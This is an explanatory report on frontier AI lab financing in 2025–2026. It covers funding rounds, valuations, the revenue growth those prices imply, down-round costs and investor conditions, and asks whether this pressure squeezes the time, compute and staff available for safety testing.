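# Large, frequent funding rounds at frontier AI labs and their effect on safety work

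## How frontier labs are funded and what safety work needs

Frontier labs are companies that train AI models that are among the most capable available. Training a single model can cost billions of dollars, and labs without a rich parent company have paid for much of this by selling new shares to investors frequently and at ever higher prices. The labs also do safety work, which means studying how to make models behave as intended, testing them for dangerous abilities, and guarding them against misuse and theft. People disagree about whether the fundraising limits this work or pays for more of it.

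OpenAI makes ChatGPT, which reached a billion monthly users in June 2026, according to *OpenAI's balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business* (Garfinkle, 2026). A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, owns part of the company. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. That purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, according to the cover pages of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed before selling shares to the public. The cover pages also describe a trust that can elect most of the board and whose trustees have no financial stake in the company.

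xAI is Elon Musk's lab. It merged with X, formerly Twitter, and then SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, acquired it, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Since that deal closed in February 2026, xAI has had a parent with a profitable business, the satellite internet service Starlink. The profits do not stretch far enough, though. The investor Tomasz Tunguz took from SpaceX's prospectus that Starlink earned $4.4 billion in operating income in 2025, while the AI segment, which also includes X, lost $6.4 billion. AI then took $7.72 billion of the $10.1 billion that SpaceX put into capital spending in the first quarter of 2026, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*.

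Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab don't have to sell shares in themselves, because their parent companies, Alphabet and Meta, fund them with profits from advertising and other businesses. Few investors could match what the parents can spend. According to Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, company-wide capital spending plans for 2026 are up to $185 billion at Alphabet and $135 billion at Meta.

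### Why a lab needs outside money

A lab pays for a model before the model earns anything. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, illustrated the effect with invented round numbers in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In his example, a lab spends $1 billion training a model. The next year, the model brings in $4 billion from customers and costs $1 billion to run, for a lifetime profit of $2 billion. That same year, the lab also spends $10 billion training the successor, so it runs $7 billion short for the year even though its first model was profitable. As long as each model costs several times more than the last, the lab needs outside money to cover the difference.

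OpenAI's accounts have roughly this shape. The writer Ed Zitron, in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, published figures from audited documents that the Financial Times also checked. (OpenAI has not released them, and Garfinkle was reluctant to lean on leaked numbers for that reason.)

| OpenAI, $ billion | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
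| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 |
| Sales, marketing and administration | 2.02 | 7.30 |
| Loss from operations | 8.78 | 20.92 |

In both years customers paid more than it cost to serve them, but the surplus, about $5.6 billion in 2025, was far smaller than research spending. More than half of that spending, $10.59 billion, went to Microsoft, and Zitron thinks it most likely paid for the computing used for training.

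The other reason is timing. Labs need compute, the chips and data-centre capacity used to train, test and operate models. Amodei told Patel that it takes a year or two to build or reserve a data centre, so a lab has to decide in 2026 how much compute it will have in late 2027, before it knows what customers will want. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025) reports that Amodei spoke of a "real dilemma" at a conference in December 2025. If the lab books too little, it turns customers away. If it books as though revenue will keep growing tenfold a year and the growth comes a year late, it goes bankrupt. Amodei had an interest in describing the problem this way, since he was defending Anthropic for spending somewhat less than some rivals, but every lab faces these lead times.

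A lab may therefore want outside capital even when it isn't losing cash. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that Anthropic had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 and still held $131 billion of the $141 billion it had ever raised. But Anthropic disclosed in November that it had $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for compute and stretching to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

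### Rounds, valuations and public offerings

A funding round is a sale of new shares to investors at an agreed price. For example, a hypothetical lab with 900 million shares might agree with investors on a price of $100 a share, which gives the existing company a pre-money valuation of $90 billion. The lab then sells 100 million new shares for $10 billion. There are now a billion shares at $100 each, so the post-money valuation is $100 billion, and the new investors own a tenth of the company. An employee who owned 1% before the round owns 0.9% after it.

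Labs choose whether to announce their valuation before new investment is added (pre-money) or after (post-money). In February 2026, OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment at a $730 billion pre-money valuation (*Scaling AI for everyone*, 2026). In May, Anthropic (2026) announced a $65 billion round at a $965 billion post-money valuation. The two can be compared by adding OpenAI's new investment, which gives a post-money valuation of $840 billion, or by subtracting Anthropic's, which gives a pre-money valuation of $900 billion.

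Investors usually judge such prices against run-rate revenue, which is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year. The State of AI, an industry guide, describes the usual method as multiplying the latest month's revenue by twelve. If the imaginary lab sold $400 million of services last month, its run-rate is $4.8 billion, and investors have paid about 21 times that. This ratio is called the revenue multiple. A fast-growing company's run-rate is well above its revenue in any year so far, and it doesn't show whether last month's customers will stay. Anthropic announced in May that its run-rate had passed $47 billion. Its actual revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24 billion.

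Suppose that a year later the lab wants to sell shares at $200. If investors still pay 21 times run-rate revenue, that revenue has to roughly double. If revenue stalls or investors will only pay a lower multiple, the lab may have to accept $80. This would be a down round, a sale at a lower share price than the one before, and everyone who bought shares or took them as pay at $100 would have a paper loss.

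Labs also borrow through convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares later, often at the next round or when the company goes public. Say investors lend $1 billion on a note that converts into 10 million shares. If the share price rises from $100 to $300, the lab owes them shares worth $3 billion and may have to record the extra $2 billion as a loss, although it has paid out no cash. Mowshowitz attributes a loss of about $80 billion in Anthropic's S-1 to this effect, which probably also explains most of the $104 billion net loss that the company reported for the first nine months of 2026. OpenAI's 2025 accounts include a $41.55 billion loss from revaluing convertible interests and warrants (rights to buy shares at a set price). The loss from operations is a better guide than the net loss to how much money a lab needs.

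An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the public. In the United States, the company must first file an S-1, which describes its accounts, governance and business risks. The company receives the money from any new shares it sells, but not from shares sold by existing holders. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a plan to sell about 801 million new shares and about 24 million from existing holders, at $70 to $78 each. Demand was stronger than that, and on November 19 investors bought 980 million shares at $83 each, for a record $81.34 billion, according to Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026). SpaceX had set the previous record, $75 billion, in June.

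A private lab's share price is set when it negotiates a funding round, so the lab can go months without learning what investors now think of it. After an IPO, the price changes as the shares trade. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and quickly fell to around $100, though nothing about the company had changed that day.

### What safety work uses

Safety work covers alignment research, testing for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, safeguards, monitoring and security. Alignment research is the attempt to make a model pursue what its developers intend, including in situations they did not train it on. Safeguards include filters that block answers to dangerous questions, such as how to make a pathogen. Monitoring means watching what models do while customers or the lab's own staff use them. Security here mostly means stopping outsiders from stealing the model.

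All of this draws on four inputs, and money is not quite any of them.

Calendar time before release matters most for pre-deployment testing, the safety tests a lab runs on a model before customers get it. For example, to find out whether a model can break into computer networks, testers build practice networks, give the model suitable tools, let it try many times, and check whether its failures came from a real limit or a poor setup. They can start on unfinished versions, but the last stages of training change how a model behaves, so earlier results carry over imperfectly and some tests have to wait for the finished version. If the testers find a problem, engineers need time to retrain the model or add a safeguard, and testers need time to check whether the fix worked.

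Safety researchers also need compute. They run models many thousands of times in tests, and they train experimental models with deliberate flaws to see whether their methods can detect the flaws. Monitoring often uses a second model to read the first one's output, so the compute it needs grows with the number of customers. All of this compute comes from the same supply that the lab uses to train new models and serve paying users. Amodei told Patel that if customers want more than the lab had forecast, the lab can end up "very profitable but have no compute for research." He was talking about research in general, and did not say whether safety research would be cut more or less than the rest.

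Safety work also needs skilled staff. Somebody who can design a good test for deception in a language model can usually also help improve the next model, so safety teams compete with the lab's own product and training teams, as well as with other companies, for the same people. Shares are a large part of the pay at these companies, so the share price set in a funding round directly affects safety teams. A rising price makes it easier to hire people, but may also make them rich enough to leave.

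The last input is management attention. Test results alone seldom settle whether a model is safe enough. Someone senior has to read them, decide whether the evidence is good enough, and sometimes hold back a model that the sales team has already promised to customers. The few executives who do this also negotiate with investors and chip suppliers.

With more money, a lab can add compute fairly quickly, though hiring staff takes longer. Once a release date is set, extra money does very little to increase the time available for safety work. The lab can run more tests in parallel, but it still has to find a problem before fixing it, and fix it before testing the fix.

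### The claim and its two main rivals

The claim that large, frequent rounds weaken safety work is really a chain of smaller claims:

1. Investors pay a high price for a lab's shares because they expect its revenue to grow very fast.
2. The lab's executives take that growth as their target, since missing it could mean a down round, unhappy employees and trouble raising the next sum.
3. To be able to serve so much revenue, and to train the models that will attract it, they sign compute contracts years ahead. These bills fall due even if the revenue doesn't come.
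4. With the bills fixed, a late release becomes more expensive, so executives hold to early dates and steer budgets towards whatever brings in revenue soonest.
5. Safety teams end up with less time, compute, staff or attention than they would have had if the lab had raised less money, or raised it less often.

A successful release can also help a lab raise its next round, which pays for its next compute commitment. Amodei told Patel that a lab without revenue "couldn't raise money" and could not make compute deals or buy more compute for the following year.

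Any of the five steps could fail. Investors might accept slower growth, executives might sign only for compute they could afford in a bad year, or safety teams might have enough slack to absorb an earlier date. The fifth step is also hard to prove because it is a comparison with a world nobody can observe. One would have to show that a lab would have tested a model for longer under different funding, not just that it tested the model in a hurry.

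One rival view is that more capital means more safety work. When Anthropic announced its May 2026 round, it listed safety and interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside a model) first among the things it expected the money to advance, ahead of compute and products. OpenAI wrote that its February round had raised the value of its foundation's stake to over $180 billion, which would let the foundation give more to causes including "AI resilience." These are statements of intent from companies that were asking for money or had just received it, but the argument behind them doesn't depend on the companies' sincerity. Much safety research needs access to the most capable models, which only well-funded labs can train. Larger budgets can pay for more researchers and more test runs even if safety's share of the total falls. A lab with plenty of cash is also less likely to be forced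 to release a model to pay its bills.

The other rival view is that labs are in a hurry because customers move to whichever model is best, not because of fundraising. Amodei told Patel that a lab that kept selling its current models and never trained another would fall behind and soon have no demand. This would be just as true of a lab with no outside shareholders. On this view, Google DeepMind and Meta should be in much the same hurry. Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's S-1 fits this view. He concludes that the company will let outside evaluators work inside it, but will slow the development of frontier models only if the whole industry does. It's hard to know how much weight to give this, because an S-1 is written for investors, and a company that told them it would slow down alone might get a lower price for its shares.

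Competition and fundraising also affect each other. A lab may raise a huge round because its rivals have just raised one, then use the money to book compute that the rivals would otherwise have taken. In that case competition is the original cause, and it affects the safety team through the round and the compute contracts.

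## The rounds since 2023 and the revenue growth their prices require

Anthropic raised $450 million in a funding round in May 2023. In May 2026 it raised $65 billion, about 144 times as much, and in November it sold shares to the public. Rounds at OpenAI and xAI grew too, though less evenly. Investors who pay such prices need revenue to keep growing for years, and we can estimate how fast with simple arithmetic.

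### Size, price and timing of the rounds

The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* lists OpenAI's earlier rounds. OpenAI (2026) announced the close of its $122 billion round on March 31. Anthropic itself published the size and valuation of each of its private rounds. xAI's valuations come from press reports and are less certain. Valuations in the table are post-money, except perhaps OpenAI's latest.

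| Company | Date | Raised ($bn) | Valuation ($bn) | Months since last | Step-up in share price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | October 2024 | 6.6 | 157 | – | – |
| OpenAI | March 2025 | 40 | 300 | 5 | 1.7× |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | 122 | 852 | 12 | 2.4× |
| OpenAI (unfinished) | November 2026 | 11 so far | 1,250 | 8 | 1.5× |
| Anthropic | March 2025 | 3.5 | 61.5 | – | – |
| Anthropic | September 2025 | 13 | 183 | 6 | 2.8× |
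| Anthropic | February 2026 | 30 | 380 | 5 | 1.9× |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | 65 | 965 | 3 | 2.4× |
| Anthropic (listing) | November 2026 | 119.5 | about 1,500 | 6 | 1.4× |
| xAI | December 2024 | 6 | about 50 | – | – |
| xAI | July 2025 | 5, plus 5 of debt | not published | 7 | – |
| xAI | January 2026 | 20 | about 230 | 6 | – |
| SpaceX (listing) | June 2026 | 75 | – | 5 | – |

The step-up for a private round is the new pre-money valuation divided by the previous post-money valuation. For OpenAI's March 2026 round, that is $730 billion divided by $300 billion, or 2.4. Labs also give shares to staff between rounds, so the share price rises by slightly less than the step-up. The xAI rows have no step-ups because xAI merged with X in 2025, so the valuations before and after the merger are for different companies. xAI no longer has a separate price because it is now part of SpaceX, whose shares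 also cover rockets and satellites.

The gaps before Anthropic's last four share sales were six, five, three and six months. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reports that OpenAI's March round had been in preparation for months. If Anthropic's sales took nearly as long to arrange, its executives spent much of 2025 and 2026 negotiating a share price or preparing to.

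Sources report several of these figures differently. OpenAI's $110 billion in February 2026 and $122 billion in March are totals for the same round, which grew before it closed. The $122 billion is the amount investors promised, and OpenAI did not have all of it because $35 billion from Amazon came with conditions.

*Anthropic raises $107.3bn in the biggest IPO ever* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts Anthropic's $81.3 billion sale of stock to the public and another $26 billion of stock that seven companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, agreed to buy at the same price. *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026) also counts $12.2 billion from about 147 million more shares bought by the banks running the IPO. Such banks usually have an option to buy extra shares at the offer price, and here they used all of it.

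The listing also shows how new investment can make a company's valuation rise faster than its share price. Anthropic's valuation rose by about 55% between May and November, but its share price rose by only 41%, and the new money accounts for most of the difference.

Reports differ on how much OpenAI has raised in its unfinished round. Investors wired $11 billion on November 6, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). Six days later, *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) cited a CNBC figure of $15 billion. The extra $4 billion may be money that investors had promised but not yet paid. The table uses the lower figure because the Financial Times was still reporting about $11 billion at the start of December, according to *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal,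 2026).

Reports also disagree about whether the $1.25 trillion includes the new money. CNBC reported that it does not, while HedgeCo.Net's *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026) cites the Financial Times as reporting that it does. The difference is less than 2% on a $20 billion round. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, put the new valuation at almost one and a half times March's, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Ongoing Raise Carries a Valuation Nearly 50% Above March* (2026).

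### How much growth a price implies

Suppose investors pay a price that values a lab at *V*, and they want their shares to gain a fraction *r* each year for *T* years. Each share must then be worth (1 + *r*)^*T* times what they paid. The lab will also issue new shares during those years, to staff and to later investors. If the number of shares grows by a fraction *d* over the whole period, the company must be worth *V*(1 + *r*)^*T*(1 + *d*) for each share to reach its target. Finally, suppose that investors at the end of the period will pay *m* times a year's revenue for the company. The revenue it needs by then is:

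**required revenue = *V*(1 + *r*)^*T*(1 + *d*) / *m***

If investors who buy OpenAI shares at a $1,250 billion valuation are to earn 20% a year for three years, and the number of shares grows by 10% over that time, the company must end up worth 1,250 × 1.728 × 1.1, or $2,376 billion. At a valuation of 10 times revenue, it would need revenue of about $238 billion, close to Microsoft's in its 2024 financial year. OpenAI's run-rate revenue is about $50 billion, so it would have to grow by 68% a year, or about 4.4% a month.

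Only the price is a fact about OpenAI, and the other inputs are assumptions. Early investors in risky companies often want returns of more than 20% a year, while large funds that buy listed shares will accept less. The assumed multiple of 10 is lower than today's because investors usually pay less for each dollar of revenue once growth slows, but it would still be high for most big companies. The next table shows the revenue needed after three years under other assumptions, with the yearly growth in brackets.

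| Later revenue multiple | 10% return | 20% return | 30% return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | $366bn (94%) | $475bn (112%) | $604bn (129%) |
| 10 | $183bn (54%) | $238bn (68%) | $302bn (82%) |
| 15 | $122bn (35%) | $158bn (47%) | $201bn (59%) |
| 25 | $73bn (14%) | $95bn (24%) | $121bn (34%) |

The bottom row keeps the multiple at its current 25 ($1,250 billion divided by $50 billion). OpenAI can then give its investors 20% a year by growing revenue 24% a year, so most of the 68% comes from assuming that the multiple will fall. With a multiple of 10 and the same return and dilution, but five years instead of three, the required growth drops to about 47% a year, though OpenAI has to sustain it for two more years.

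OpenAI's run-rate revenue grew 77% in the year to September 2026, according to Financial Times figures cited by Deutscher. To grow the required 68% a year, OpenAI would have to keep up almost that pace for three more years from a much larger base.

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion is about $67 billion annualized. To justify the listing price under the same assumptions, annual revenue would have to reach about $285 billion in three years, which means growing 62% a year. The required growth rises with the share price. EconoTimes reported the shares at roughly $82 in late November, close to the $83 offer price, and above $110 a week later. By December 4 they were 45% above the offer price, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Under the same assumptions, justifying that price would take growth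 of about 83% a year.

A good objection is that an investor can buy shares at a $1,250 billion valuation without expecting OpenAI to reach $238 billion in revenue. Suppose the investor sees a one-in-ten chance that OpenAI will be worth $20 trillion in three years, because it has built AI that can do most jobs, and a nine-in-ten chance that it will be worth only $418 billion. The average of these outcomes is the same $2,376 billion. This is a reasonable way to think about the labs. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's S-1 as describing a core business plan of using AI to build better AI, and the company warns that it will lose to rivals if it fails to do this. But an investor who thinks this way sees a nine-in-ten chance that the shares will lose about 70% of their value. The lab's managers and staff would have to live through that loss, so a price based on a small chance of huge success hardly makes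 them safer from a down round.

### Multiples at successive rounds

Revenue multiples show whether prices rose because revenue grew or because investors became willing to pay more for each dollar of it. OpenAI's figures in the next table come from its statements that it was earning $1 billion a quarter at the end of 2024 and $2 billion a month in March 2026. Anthropic published a run-rate with each private round, and the figure in the last row is its third-quarter revenue times four.

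| Sale | Run-rate revenue ($bn) | Revenue multiple |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, October 2024 | about 4 | 39 |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | 24 | 36 |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | 50 | 25 |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | 5 | 37 |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 14 | 27 |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | 47 | 21 |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | 67 | 22 |

Anthropic's valuation rose about eightfold between September 2025 and its listing, while its multiple fell by two-fifths. Revenue growth explains the whole rise and more. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* calculates that the run-rate Anthropic reported rose about 47-fold in roughly sixteen months. OpenAI's multiple fell as well. (The two companies' multiples aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners in full and OpenAI's $50 billion does not. This makes Anthropic look cheaper.)

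Fast revenue growth can make an excessive price look ordinary within months. In March 2025 investors agreed to value OpenAI at $300 billion, which was 81 times its 2024 revenue but 23 times its 2025 revenue. Investors have been paying less and less per dollar of revenue, so a lab whose revenue stops growing has little reason to expect a higher price in its next round.

### What a down round costs

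Missing the required growth rate does not immediately harm a lab that has cash. The harm begins when the lab has to sell shares again and can only do so at a lower price than in the previous round.

Some of the cost comes from the terms on which investors bought earlier shares. Investors in private companies usually receive preferred shares, which may entitle them to get their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything, or protect them if the company later sells shares for less. In *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (2020), the finance professors Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev used legal filings to value each class of share separately at 135 American private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. They found that post-money valuations, which price every share at the price of the newest, overstated what the companies were worth by 48% on average.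 In 30% of the companies, the newest investors had the right to be paid before all other investors if the company did badly, and in 24% they could block an IPO at a lower price.

The hypothetical lab from the previous section shows how such a protection works. Investors bought 100 million of its shares for $10 billion, at $100 each, and there are a billion shares in all. The lab now sells another 100 million at $80. If the earlier investors have the strongest kind of protection, a full ratchet, they are entitled to as many shares as $10 billion would have bought at $80, which is 125 million. The other holders, including staff, see their stakes shrink to pay for the extra 25 million. A milder and more common version adjusts the price by a weighted average:

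adjusted price = $100 × (1,000 + 80) / (1,000 + 100) = $98.18

The company had 1,000 million existing shares. The new $8 billion bought 100 million more, but would have bought only 80 million at the old price. The earlier investors then get about 101.9 million shares, so the other shareholders lose very little.

The companies Gornall and Strebulaev studied were much smaller than today's labs, and a lab that investors compete to fund may not have to offer them strong protections. Preferred shares also normally convert to ordinary shares at an IPO. Now that Anthropic is listed, a falling share price mainly hurts employees' pay and the company's ability to raise more money.

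Staff bear a more direct cost. If the share price falls from $100 to $80, an employee's $1 million in shares becomes worth $800,000, and an option to buy at $100 is worth nothing if it has to be used that day. To offer a recruit the same pay as before, the lab must give 25% more shares, which dilutes everyone else. It also has to compete with labs whose shares are rising, and its researchers can easily work out what they would have earned there.

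Suppliers watch the price because they are counting on future payments. OpenAI had more than $665 billion of chip and data-centre commitments in July, according to a report in The Information that Deutscher cites. A company building a data centre for OpenAI may want more money upfront if it starts to doubt that OpenAI can raise the rest. Some evidence suggests that suppliers' shareholders worry about this too. Forlini reports that shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, fell 12% on December 4 after news that OpenAI's revenue had stalled. Nvidia's fell 8%, although a difficult Senate hearing the day before probably contributed.

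Earlier backers would also have to record losses. AllMind notes that Amazon added about $50.5 billion to the stated value of its Anthropic shares in the second quarter of 2026, largely because of the price in the May round. A lower price would reverse some of that gain. The Energy Mag cites a Reuters report that SoftBank took out a $40 billion bridge loan, partly to fund its investment in OpenAI.

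All the step-ups in the table of rounds are above one, so the table shows no down rounds at OpenAI or Anthropic, and these costs are inferred from other companies. They still give executives good reasons to avoid a down round. A lab in difficulty can instead sell fewer shares, wait, or keep the headline price and give investors better terms. OpenAI did two of these in autumn 2026.

### OpenAI's unfinished round

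OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026. In August, Friar told staff that it would be a public company in 2027, but on September 12 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Fortune that "right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public." *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports that large investors had meanwhile offered to invest at a valuation of about $1.2 trillion. OpenAI thought it was worth at least $1.5 trillion. A person familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that the extra money could let OpenAI delay its listing by one or two quarters.

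OpenAI decided to seek $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more. Around the same time, it lowered its revenue figure. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI told investors in September that its annualised revenue would be $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had told them a month earlier. AI shares fell when the Financial Times published the correction on October 8. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Axios, 2026) reports that the higher figure had counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does, so the reduction reflected a change in accounting rather than a loss of customers.

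The correction still raised the price investors were asked to pay relative to revenue. At a valuation of $1.4 trillion and revenue of $70 billion, the multiple was 20. OpenAI then cut the valuation by 11%, to $1.25 trillion, but the revenue figure had fallen by 29%, to $50 billion, so the multiple rose to 25. An investor who compared OpenAI with Anthropic on the same accounting might have minded less, since $1.25 trillion is only 18 times the $70 billion figure. Landymore, citing the Financial Times, describes investors as frustrated that they could not see clearly into OpenAI's finances.

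Some investors had pushed back on the higher price, according to *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026). On October 22 OpenAI asked investors to sign by the end of the following week. AI shares fell on the day of the deadline, and some investors cut their commitments. By October 31 the target was down to $20 billion, according to *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026). OpenAI also planned to approach family offices and wealthy individuals, HedgeCo.Net reports. One financial adviser told the Financial Times that no wealthy clients were interested, and that there had been "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors.

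After Anthropic listed, investors who wanted a stake in a frontier lab could buy shares in one with more revenue and smaller losses than OpenAI, and sell them on any trading day. "The biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO is OpenAI," an investor in both companies told the Financial Times. Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation was below the $2 trillion people had first expected, which made OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation harder to defend.

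On December 1 the $20 billion round was still open, and OpenAI had given investors more time to join. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) gives the first half of 2027 as the new date for the listing, which some had expected in 2026.

OpenAI's accounts explain much of the reluctance. In the third quarter it had revenue of about $10 billion and an operating loss of $13.5 billion. The press has also reported a loss of $10.9 billion, which is an adjusted figure. The quarter's operating loss was almost two-thirds of the operating loss for all of 2025. Forlini reports that OpenAI now expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year, more than it had planned. It has about $130 billion on its balance sheet, according to a source who knows its finances, so at this rate it could go almost three years without new money. It is less clear how it would pay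 for the compute it has already ordered for later years.

In this episode, investors were objecting to how much OpenAI spends as well as demanding faster growth, and a lab that wanted to please them could order less compute or put off some of its research. The wider market mattered too. Landymore mentions a sell-off in AI shares and fears of stricter regulation after the Democrats won the midterm elections. Even so, news of slower growth made OpenAI's position worse. OpenAI ended November with run-rate revenue of about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its own plan, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Forlini cites. Growth of 4.4% a month would have raised revenue by about 9% over that time.

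Run-rate revenue is an imprecise measure, especially for OpenAI. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) describes OpenAI's version as revenue from current subscriptions combined with a projection of how much customers will use its services over the next year. OpenAI would not tell Forlini how it calculates the figure. It called itself "rapidly growing" and said its run-rate from business customers had doubled in the third quarter.

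### How closely revenue follows the best model

People close to OpenAI attribute much of the stall to the poor reception of GPT-6.2. Forlini quotes an early tester who "genuinely hated" parts of it and preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding, but was impressed by how well OpenAI's system operated a computer. Within weeks, Google's Neon model and Amazon's Ergo came out to better reviews. According to Landymore, insiders said OpenAI's existing customers had not increased their spending.

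The months before that fit the same pattern. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in November that the company had a slow first half of 2026 and that growth picked up after it launched GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Revenue grew by about 50% from the second quarter to the third. Brockman also credited OpenAI's coding tools and its ChatGPT Work application for the growth. When OpenAI argued in September that it was worth $1.5 trillion, it cited GPT-5.6 Sol, that model's successor GPT-6 Astra, and demand for its coding tool Codex.

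Anthropic's growth, by contrast, slowed that summer. Its third-quarter revenue was 45% higher than its second-quarter revenue. Combining that figure with its revenue for the first nine months gives about $4.9 billion for the first quarter and $11.6 billion for the second, an increase of roughly 140%. The second quarter had beaten the $10.9 billion projection reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street*. Mowshowitz blames the slowdown on a period when Anthropic's models were worse in practice than its rivals'. Users disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, some had concerns about how long Anthropic kept their data when they used its Fable model, and GPT-6 Astra was impressive. Mowshowitz also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer, which would also have slowed growth.

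OpenAI's growth picked up in the same months, which weakens the summer explanation. The two companies grew at about the same rate in the third quarter, though one was above its earlier trend and the other below. A better model seems to have caused both shifts without producing a clear winner that quarter. This evidence covers only two companies over less than a year, and some of it comes from anonymous insiders, who may find it easier to blame a model than a sales plan.

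The way customers pay makes a quick response plausible, though. Many businesses pay by usage and can send their next request to another company's model with a small change to their software. EconoTimes reports that the typical Anthropic customer generated about nine times as much revenue as a year earlier, but growth that comes from higher usage can slow as soon as users prefer something else. Monthly ChatGPT subscribers are probably slower to leave, but OpenAI now makes most of its money from businesses, so it is more exposed to switching than it used to be.

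A weak model can therefore wipe out a quarter's revenue growth, and a strong one can restore it. This gives executives who must justify their company's valuation a reason to release the next model early, and also a reason to hold it back if it isn't good enough, as the reception of GPT-6.2 must have reminded OpenAI. The complaints about GPT-6.2, however, were about how well it worked. Customers notice bad code within a day, but they have almost no way to tell whether a lab cut short its tests for dangerous abilities.

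## Conditions that investors attach to their money

A lab that announces a $50 billion investment may receive only $15 billion at first. Investors often pay in tranches, or installments, and may hold one back until the lab meets a condition. Such a condition gives executives a more definite target than a share price does, because they know what they have to achieve and how much money they will get for it.

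### Why investors pay in parts

Suppose a lab needs $10 billion for a project with an even chance of working. The investor's shares will be worth $24 billion if it works and nothing if it fails. An investor who pays everything at the start gains $2 billion on average. Another investor pays $4 billion at the start and the other $6 billion only after seeing that the project works. This investor spends $7 billion on average and gains $5 billion. Being able to stop paying if the project fails is therefore worth $3 billion.

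Repeated funding rounds work like tranches, except that the two sides agree on a new price each time. In a 1995 paper, *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, the economist Paul Gompers studied a random sample of 794 venture-backed companies. Investors checked on companies more often in industries with few physical assets and heavy research spending, where outsiders find it hard to judge managers and have little to sell if the company fails. They kept the option to stop funding companies that were unlikely to go public.

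Frontier labs spend heavily on research and raise money at short intervals. Investors paid a higher price in each round, which suggests they were eager to invest, so distrust probably isn't the main reason the rounds came so close together.

Staging can also make a company hurry to suit its investors. In a 1996 paper on what he called grandstanding, Gompers examined 433 stock market listings of venture-backed companies. Companies backed by young venture firms were nearly two years younger when they listed than those with established backers. A young firm needs a successful listing to attract money for its next fund, so it has a reason to list companies before they are ready. Amazon and Google have no such need, but SoftBank might, since it borrowed heavily to invest in OpenAI and a listing would make its stake easier to sell.

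### The known conditions

| Investor and lab | Money at stake | What unlocks it | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SoftBank, OpenAI (2025) | $20bn of a $40bn round | A new corporate structure | End of 2025 |
| Amazon, OpenAI (2026) | $35bn | A listing, or a secret milestone | End of 2028 |
| SoftBank and Nvidia, OpenAI (2026) | $30bn each, in three instalments | No known test | Over the year |
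| Google, Anthropic (2026) | $30bn | Revenue and other targets | 2030 |
| Amazon, Anthropic (2026) | $20bn | Delivery of computing capacity | About May 2029 |

Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), the contract behind the $35 billion, is public in redacted form. It allowed Amazon to buy the remaining shares at any time at the price set in February, and required it to buy them all if either of two events occurred. The first was OpenAI publicly filing its S-1 in preparation for a listing. Amazon would owe the money soon after the filing, before OpenAI had sold any shares to the public. The second was a "Mandatory Funding Event", whose definition is redacted.

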